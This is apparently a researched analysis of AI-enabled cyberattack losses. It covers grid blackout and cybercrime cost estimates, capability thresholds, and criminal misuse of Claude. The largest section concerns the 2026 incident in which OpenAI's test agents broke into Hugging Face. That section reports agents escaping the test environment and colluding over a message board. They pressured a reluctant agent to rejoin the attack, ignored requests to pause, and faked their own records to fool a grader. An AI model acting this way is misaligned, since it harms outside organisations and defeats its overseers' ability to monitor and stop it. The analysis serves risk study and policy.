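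Two past disasters allow a rough estimate of the death toll. The 2003 blackout killed 11 people, according to *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures*. Scaling that up to 700 million person-days without power gives about 80 deaths. Hurricane Ida killed more than 80 people in 2021 and left more than a million households in Louisiana without power for over a week, nearly half of them for about another week. Scaling up Ida's death toll in the same way gives about 2,000. The first estimate is probably too low, because generators run out of fuel and medicines run short as a blackout goes on. The second includes people who died from the storm itself. Either estimate would put a week-long blackout in the intermediate range, even without counting economic losses.

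Johansmeyer uses Hurricane Ida to argue that societies cope with long blackouts better than people fear. Louisiana had been through another major hurricane the year before and was in the middle of the pandemic, yet there was no civil unrest. There was also none during the 2003 blackout or in 2022, when Hurricane Ian cut power to more than 5 million people. The exception is New York's 25-hour blackout in 1977, when rioting and looting may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. Johansmeyer counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, though two earlier studies found 176 and 225. He thinks unrest depends more on existing grievances than on how long a blackout lasts.

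This is good evidence against the social breakdown in the Lloyd's scenario, where looting spreads and people stop going out after dark, but weaker evidence that a blackout forty times as large as Ida's would be manageable. After a hurricane, unaffected states send crews and supplies, but a blackout across half the eastern United States would leave fewer neighbouring states able to help. People can also prepare for a storm they see coming. Utility Dive reports that utilities have become good at handling short outages, which most of their planning has covered.

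Johansmeyer doubts that a blackout caused by hacking would last a week, because cyber damage is usually easier to undo than storm damage. That argument holds for a cascading failure but not for an attack that destroys generators. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can also deliberately strike again once the power is back.

### Why $10 billion makes a better trigger

AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they require extra safeguards. Van der Merwe argues that the $100 billion blackout is a poor basis for a threshold, at least if the safeguards are costly and specific to this scenario. AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so other thresholds should already have applied. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation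 seems to restrain them, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk. He considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and a more useful basis for a threshold.

The arithmetic supports him, since a loss of $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days without power, such as 70 million people losing power for one day. A cascade could cause an outage of that size without destroying equipment or stopping the recovery, which are the hardest parts of the larger attack.

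States may also prefer the smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state that wants to cause billions of dollars in losses but not enough to make retaliation certain. The state attacks one large utility and cuts off power to about a million customers. At the Dragos and Brattle rate of $390 per customer per day, the outage would cost $390 million a day and reach $10 billion in 26 days. If all of the utility's 7 to 9 million customers lost power, losses would reach $10 billion in three or four days.

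So even a $10 billion threshold is high. It is about 1,200 times the damage from the 2015 attack in Ukraine, and 35 times what Russia might have caused in 2022 with a full day's blackout. A company that wanted warning of the kinds of attacks states have attempted would need a threshold nearer to $1 billion.

### If AI agents do the coordinating

Van der Merwe's argument assumes that coordination is hard to achieve, but AI agents may soon make it easy. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an emerging trend of agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. In June, an attacker used multiple agents to test malicious software against security products. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in a real attack on the company Hugging Face.

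Agents would mainly replace labour. Someone with enough computing power can run 1,000 copies of a model on an operation that only the most capable states could staff with 1,000 people. The copies could work on many utilities at once and share what they learn. The attacker would still have to stay hidden, and copies of one model might leave similar traces everywhere, so a single discovery could expose the whole operation.

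They would also need knowledge that is hard to get. Tomes noted in 2024 that AI models probably lacked detailed information about grid equipment because manufacturers and utilities keep it private, though a wealthy state could buy the equipment and study it. No one can rehearse on the real grid, either. Russia's specialists made mistakes in 2016 despite their experience. Even Mythos Preview usually failed in AISI's simulated industrial plant, which nobody was defending.

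If agents did overcome these problems, van der Merwe's case against the $100 billion trigger would become stronger in one respect. An AI system that could manage hundreds of break-ins at once could also attack banks, hospitals or telephone networks, so a safeguard designed only for the grid would be too narrow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* compares AI that could attack critical infrastructure entirely by itself to nuclear weapons. A single week-long blackout would be far less destructive than a nuclear war, so the comparison makes sense only if attackers could repeat such attacks or hit several kinds of infrastructure at once.

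The gap between the two thresholds might shrink, however. A human organisation that can cause a $10 billion blackout needs years of recruitment and training to cause one ten times as large. AI agents might need only more computing power for much of that growth. A developer that waited for signs of the larger ability could then have very little time to respond, which is another reason to act at $10 billion or below.

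Easier coordination would probably matter most for states such as North Korea and Iran, which have some skilled hackers but far fewer than the leading powers. These states would still have to fear retaliation. A terrorist group might not, but it would depend on AI for nearly every step of the attack.

Defenders can use agents as well. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged more than $1 billion in subsidised AI tools and other resources to protect Ukraine's critical infrastructure. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ukraine's government will use the tools to automate parts of its cybersecurity. Such tools could help utilities find intruders before they act. Once a blackout has begun, defenders also have a coordination problem. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that US agencies still need to coordinate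 better even in smaller attacks, and proposes a joint operations centre with one agency clearly in charge.

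## Many small attacks that add up to a large loss

AI-enabled hacking could also cause losses in the intermediate range without any single disaster. If AI makes ordinary fraud, data theft and extortion cheaper, criminals can attack more people and firms. Each loss may be small enough for the victim or an insurer to absorb, yet the total can pass $1 billion a year. The attackers don't need elite exploits or coordination with each other. The losses may also attract little attention because no single day looks unusual.

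### Which victims are worth attacking

To tailor an attack, someone skilled has to study the victim's systems, find a way in and decide what is worth stealing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of people who can do this has protected most organisations for over a decade. Criminals have either concentrated on a few rich victims or run generic automated tools against thousands of others. They have also mostly ignored obscure programs, because an exploit takes about as much work to develop however many people use the software.

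On average, an attack pays when:

chance of success × amount taken > cost of the attempt

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal pays a hacker $2,000 for a week's work on one firm, and that 5% of such attempts bring in money. To break even, the criminal needs each success to bring in $40,000. An AI agent makes the same attempt for $50 but succeeds only 1% of the time, so each success needs to bring in only $5,000. If criminals can extract about 1% of a firm's yearly revenue, using the AI agent lowers the revenue of the smallest firm worth attacking from $4 million to $500,000.

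Suppose also that 2 million firms lie between those two sizes, and that criminals attack each of them once a year. The attacks cost the criminals $100 million, and 20,000 of them succeed, bringing in an average of $10,000 each, or $200 million in total. If each victim also spends $40,000 on recovery, the average victim loses $50,000 and the total loss is $1 billion.

The $50 figure is plausible, since a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. But nobody was defending that network, so the success rate against real firms is much harder to estimate than the cost.

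AI may also increase how much criminals take from each victim. Zhuo and colleagues point out that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring the extortion to each victim cost too much. An AI agent can read thousands of stolen documents and pick out the ones a firm would pay most to keep private.

Some of the people whose work AI might replace are forced to do it. United Nations estimates cited by Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that criminals may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and making them run online scams. AI could reduce the demand for trafficked workers by doing their work, or increase it by making each worker more profitable.

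### What cybercrime costs now

The damage from a given percentage rise in crime depends on how much damage crime already does. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of that damage, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and then built their own from the sources they trusted most.

| Type of cost | Main evidence | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | Survey of about 10,000 American adults | about $200 billion |
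| Theft from organisations, and the cost of responding | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | about $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | Half of world spending on cybersecurity | about $100 billion |
| Total | | about $500 billion |

The 90% confidence interval for the worldwide total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys of random samples include crimes that police figures miss, since most victims never report them, but extending the results to the whole world requires some bold assumptions.

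In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread across all UK businesses, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for each firm's other incidents, multiply by the number of UK businesses, and scale the total up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world, in proportion to economic output. The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

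They acknowledge that the tripling is a guess. If each firm's worst incident were its only cost, the world total would be about $60 billion. Affected businesses faced roughly 20 attacks a year on average, and if every attack cost as much as the worst one, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The survey could also miss very large losses because it collected cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees.

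The figure for individuals is just as uncertain. The American survey, from 2020, covered six crimes that cost the average adult $49 a year, mostly through bank and card fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues assume these six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but they report the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% would raise the estimate of losses to individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total to roughly $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

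The $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 provides a rough check. Scaled up to the world economy, it implies losses of $70 billion to $630 billion, depending on whether victims report 90% or 10% of cybercrimes. This range covers only the money taken. None of these estimates includes stolen trade secrets, lost trust in online services or the distress of people who lose their savings.

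### Where the trillion-dollar figures come from

The best-known figure is far higher. *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats Cybersecurity Ventures' prediction that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, about a tenth of the world economy. The firm says the cost has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. Steady growth of 15% a year from the 2021 figure would produce $10.5 trillion in 2025. The figure is therefore a projection, and it is only as reliable as its starting point and assumed growth rate.

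Part of the gap exists because Cybersecurity Ventures also counts lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. But those extra categories would have to cost around $10 trillion a year to explain the whole gap.

Other large figures come from people misreading RAND's *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk* (2018), which used three models and got totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that the two lower totals leave out the probability of an attack and add up what would be lost if attackers successfully hit everything exposed to them. The $10.1 trillion total even includes assets no hacker could affect, such as a cornfield.

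RAND's $22.5 trillion figure equals 22% of the world economy. It assumes that whole industries lose the same share of their revenue as the victims of about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a commercial database. RAND was trying to measure how much is exposed to attack, so its figures are poor estimates of actual losses but may still be useful for planning. High estimates from security companies are harder to excuse, since they help the companies sell their products.

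### How little AI would have to add

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would have to increase it by only 0.2% to add $1 billion, 2% to add $10 billion and 20% to add $100 billion. These percentages depend on the baseline. If the true total is $100 billion, adding $10 billion takes a 10% increase, and if it is $1 trillion, it takes 1%. Either way, criminals could do this by using existing methods a little more efficiently. (Whether a yearly total like this should count as a catastrophe is a separate question.)

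Nobody could detect a 2% rise in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten. The UK AISI notes that fraud is especially hard to study, because criminals conceal it and reports often don't specify which AI model they used or how well existing defences worked. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud operations hire. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether damage from each type of crime had risen by, say, 20%.

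Defenders use AI too, so its net effect could even be to reduce losses. But spending on security is concentrated in large firms and rich countries, so the small firms, clinics and local governments that automation makes worth attacking are likely to be among the last to benefit from better defences.

### Modelling the attacks one at a time

A figure for total crime doesn't show which attacks AI would make worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the research organisation SaferAI and others, estimates AI's effect in each of nine attack scenarios. The table's last column gives the estimated change in expected yearly losses if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025.

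| Attacker | Attack | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a firm's invoice payments | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank's or company's servers with traffic | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
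| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large power utility | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

Each scenario multiplies four quantities:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers assume that, without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 ransomware attempts a year against small firms. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful attack does about $800,000 in damage, for an expected total of $102 million a year. Only about a fifth of the damage is ransom, because most victims refuse to pay and recovery is expensive.

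The researchers checked these assumptions against known ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the members of these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting into the network (60%) and encrypting the files (80%). If AI raised the chance at every step by a tenth of its value, the overall chance would more than double, to about 15%. This supports Saxe's argument that a little help at every stage is valuable.

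The researchers used two public tests of hacking skill to estimate what AI changes. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to get into a small firm's network with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain level. The answers link each test score to a probability, so anyone can look up the probability for a new model's score. The experts also gave a range for each answer, and the researchers used these ranges to calculate a range of possible losses.

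Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions, but only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible ones.

The two falls in the table may partly result from this method. Claude reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also tended to give narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that raise the average.

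The amounts are extremely uncertain. For ransomware against small firms, Claude's answers give a most likely loss of $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that could solve every task in both tests, the most likely loss is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $102 million figure without AI comes from simply multiplying best guesses, so subtracting it from these figures would not show what AI adds. The human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

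The tests are also a weak guide to some of the crimes. Neither test includes phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated rise. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files.

The experts disagreed about whether technical skill is the main obstacle. Ransomware groups often rent their software from larger criminal organisations, and one, LockBit, has asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI doesn't provide the deposit or the reputation that makes a threat credible. Some experts also thought groups would avoid making many more attacks for fear of attracting the police.

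A more basic problem is that the model treats its four quantities as independent. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the method, a critic points out that the number of attacks could rise sharply once criminals find that they are profitable. Heavy losses would also push victims to improve their defences, and criminals would run out of easy targets. SaferAI's researchers largely agree, and say the biggest drawback of such models is probably that they are static.

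My invented example of 2 million firms has the same weakness.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude helped break into the networks, chose which data to take, and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of tailoring cheap. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000, though victims may not have paid that much.

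Three months later Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers divided the work between people and Claude. People set the goals and built the software that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. Claude then scanned the targets' systems, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through a victim's cloud network. It decided what to try next without waiting for instructions. It also prepared tens of thousands of internal records for theft, but a person directed the final download.

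The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They stole information, and that harm is hard to express in dollars. An attacker has also reportedly used Claude against a Mexican water utility. Interrupting a utility's service can do more harm than stealing its data.

These are the most striking cases, so we can learn little from them about the typical attacker. Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malicious software, and about as many used it to hide code from security products. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

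Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers, including those with low or moderate skill, increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered.

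The rise may be partly because Anthropic got better at detecting such work. The sample also leaves out accounts that Anthropic never caught, and attackers who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models privately. The score doesn't measure losses, so a rise from 33% to 56% doesn't mean the damage grew by a similar amount.

### Whether a small improvement matters

Analysts at CSIS and participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable have described attackers' use of AI as only incremental. That seems right for most of the 832 accounts. Their users mostly got help writing and disguising malicious code, which criminals could already do without AI. The median account used 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, and this number did not change between the two halves of the year.

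The espionage campaign is harder to call incremental, because its attackers had Claude carry out most of the stages of an attack in sequence, which saves far more labour than help with a single script. They used 30 of the techniques, no more than some of the low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues expect such automation to spread, and 80% of the accounts they studied already used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. Open-weight models have also become much better at hacking since the study ended in March 2026, and Anthropic can't ban anyone from using those.

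Losses could still be large even if the sceptics are right about the typical attacker. A slight improvement in attackers' abilities may not make a worm or a week-long blackout any more likely, because few attackers have the abilities these require. But fraud and extortion already happen on such a large scale that a 2% increase would cost victims about another $10 billion a year.

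## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Every attack described so far, real or modelled, began with a person who decided to carry it out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED points out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to break into anyone else's servers. The known damage was far below the intermediate range. But hundreds of agents took part, and the attack was over before anyone at OpenAI connected it to the company's tests.

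### What the agents were trying to do

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its customers' versions so it could measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the hacking that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

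Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software, and escaped the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

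The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

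Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### How the attack became public

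| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing whose they are |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
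| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. Staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

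OpenAI was slower to give details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions two days after the announcement.

The company had also missed several warnings. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test, but they decided it could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

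Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI says it found out from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, followed by the discovery of Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. In either case, OpenAI found out almost a week after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, and the agents had spent part of that time breaking further into OpenAI's own research network.

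### What the agents took and what it cost

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and keys for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, part of which they copied to a public page. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. When it announced the attack, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customers' data.

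The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen credentials and attack code in an account on another platform, which OpenAI doesn't name. At OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

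There is no published estimate of the attack's total cost. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, but that figure doesn't measure damage. Hugging Face's known costs include investigators, rebuilt servers and replaced credentials. Even if the total matched the $376 million cost of the Anthem breach, it would be well short of $1 billion.

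OpenAI's largest loss may be the delay to its research. The company temporarily stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The delay is not necessarily a loss to society.

### Would the damage have stayed small with another goal or target?

The agents wanted information about a grader and had no reason to destroy anything. They became less interested when they learned little from Hugging Face's data. Some agents refused to take part, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data.

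These scruples did little to prevent the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help their peers. One stopped because it did not want to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed.

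The agents had enough access to do more harm than they did. For example, they modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached the company's live software. It is unknown whether they would have done serious damage if it had helped them, and METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out of the investigation. But a malicious operator could simply give similar agents a destructive goal.

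The attack was also largely confined to Hugging Face, but many other firms depend on it. If the agents had planted malicious code in popular models, the harm could have spread to anyone who downloaded them, much as NotPetya spread through Ukrainian accounting software. This too is conjecture, since someone might have noticed the changes before the harm spread.

We also don't know how the agents would have done against a different kind of target. Hugging Face says that AI platforms are unusually exposed because they process data that strangers upload, and the agents exploited this. A power company would have been harder in some ways, because the agents would have needed to understand industrial equipment. A small hospital might have been easier, since it would probably lack Hugging Face's monitoring.

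In the early hours of 12 July, many agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face ended the attack the next day by shutting out the remaining agents. Like WannaCry's kill switch, the sudden stop may not be repeated in the next attack, which could last longer.

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it could stop the agents because they ran on its computers. It shut down the test on 20 July and the whole family of research models by 23 July. Being able to shut agents down strongly limits accidents at a company that watches them. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. A worm as fast as WannaCry would have finished spreading long before OpenAI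 noticed anything. A company also could not stop agents in this way if a criminal ran them on an open-weight model, or if they carried their own model from computer to computer, as the experimental worm of Guan and colleagues did.

### An attack without a willing attacker

In the expected-damage formula, low willingness to attack reduces the estimated risk from the most capable attackers. OpenAI had the ability to attack Hugging Face but, as far as anyone knows, no wish to, so the formula would have given an expected damage of zero.

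For accidents, the willingness term could give way to a measure of how often agents attack someone when nobody asks them to:

expected accidental damage = number of runs × chance of an attack per run × average damage per attack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 large tests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to an attack on an outsider. The chance of at least one attack in the year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If safeguards made an attack a hundred times less likely in each test, the yearly chance would fall to about 1%.

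A reduction that large may be possible. After the incident, OpenAI tested the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products. It found that they could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But this was a single test, and OpenAI designed it after learning what had gone wrong.

Under the changed formula, the risk grows as companies run more agents, even if the number of malicious people stays the same. Fear of prosecution or retaliation restrains states and criminal groups, but it can only make a company more careful beforehand, because a company cannot call off an attack it doesn't know about.

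The chance of an accident may also rise with ability. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent because this helps with hard problems, but it also kept these agents going when their tasks were impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. Accidents could still do less damage on average than deliberate attacks, since an agent looking for information gains nothing by wiping disks, but one known case is not enough to estimate the average.

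### Coordination among hundreds of agents

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents divided up the work, with some looking for credentials and others for flaws. One agent, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Agents agreed on signals for holding, vetoing and stopping an action. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group, occasionally after another agent pressured them.

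The attack is practical evidence about the obstacle that van der Merwe thought would limit attacks on the power grid. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having high-level access to several clusters. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

But the agents also duplicated work, got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents concentrated mainly on one company, which caught them within days, whereas anyone attacking the grid would have to stay hidden at many sites.

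### Warning shot, security failure or loss of control?

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but is evidence that something much worse could happen. The evidence is valuable because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, while Hugging Face was a real company with security staff and working alarms. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied.

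In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, calls OpenAI's announcement PR first and an apology second. An AI company can benefit from a story about how powerful its models are. However, METR's independent report confirms the scale of the attack, and exaggerating would have been a strange choice for a company likely to face investigations.

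Several state officials see the attack as an ordinary failure by OpenAI. In August Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its model attacked another company. Bird belonged to a coalition of states that warned of an "imminent risk of substantial harm". The missed warnings support the officials' view, as does OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could have isolated the tests better and monitored them, though no operator could have patched the previously unknown flaws that the agents used.

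Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop. These agents clearly met the first half of the definition. The second half is more doubtful. For most of July, OpenAI's main problem was that it did not know what its agents were doing, and it stopped them fairly quickly once it looked.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records, which makes this distinction less comforting. METR found faked entries, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people, but similar techniques could hide an attack from the staff responsible for stopping it.

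The attack happened because the operator made mistakes, but those mistakes would have mattered much less a year or two earlier, when models could rarely turn a flaw into a working exploit. The best argument for treating the incident as a warning is that other companies will make mistakes with models at least as capable.

### California's lawsuit

Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law, and he wants a court to make the company change them and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

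Hutchins notes that hacking is normally a crime only if done knowingly, which makes an accidental attack hard to prosecute. California Attorney General Bonta avoids this difficulty by suing over how OpenAI developed and tested its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

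Bonta describes the harm mainly as a danger to the public, arguing that any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk in a future incident. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is of limited use for estimating the rate of accidents, because a loss of control in a test can be anything from a minor breach of the rules to an attack on another company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

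OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If the problem is as common as OpenAI says, the chance of an accident somewhere in the industry is higher than OpenAI's record alone suggests.

Bonta also argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. These precautions could cost more than the damage from the attack itself. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime already adds about $100 billion a year to spending on defence. If fear of runaway agents raised that amount by 1%, the increase would be $1 billion a year, although it would be hard to work out how much of it any one company caused.

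## The case for a separate tier of risk

Several laws and company policies apply only to risks of damage above a certain threshold. They already treat very large disasters as a separate tier of risk, although their thresholds differ. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, does not depend on how much damage the attack on Hugging Face did.

### Thresholds in state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the most advanced AI models. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, archived by AGORA).

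The governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to follow the rules they publish, but it does not itself forbid them to release a dangerous model.

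SB 53 covers risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It originally applied to harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced that definition with California's. The amended law is now part of the state's code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

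| Law | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | "Mass casualties" (no number) | At least $500 million | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, New York, original version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, amended version | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force from 1 January 2027 |

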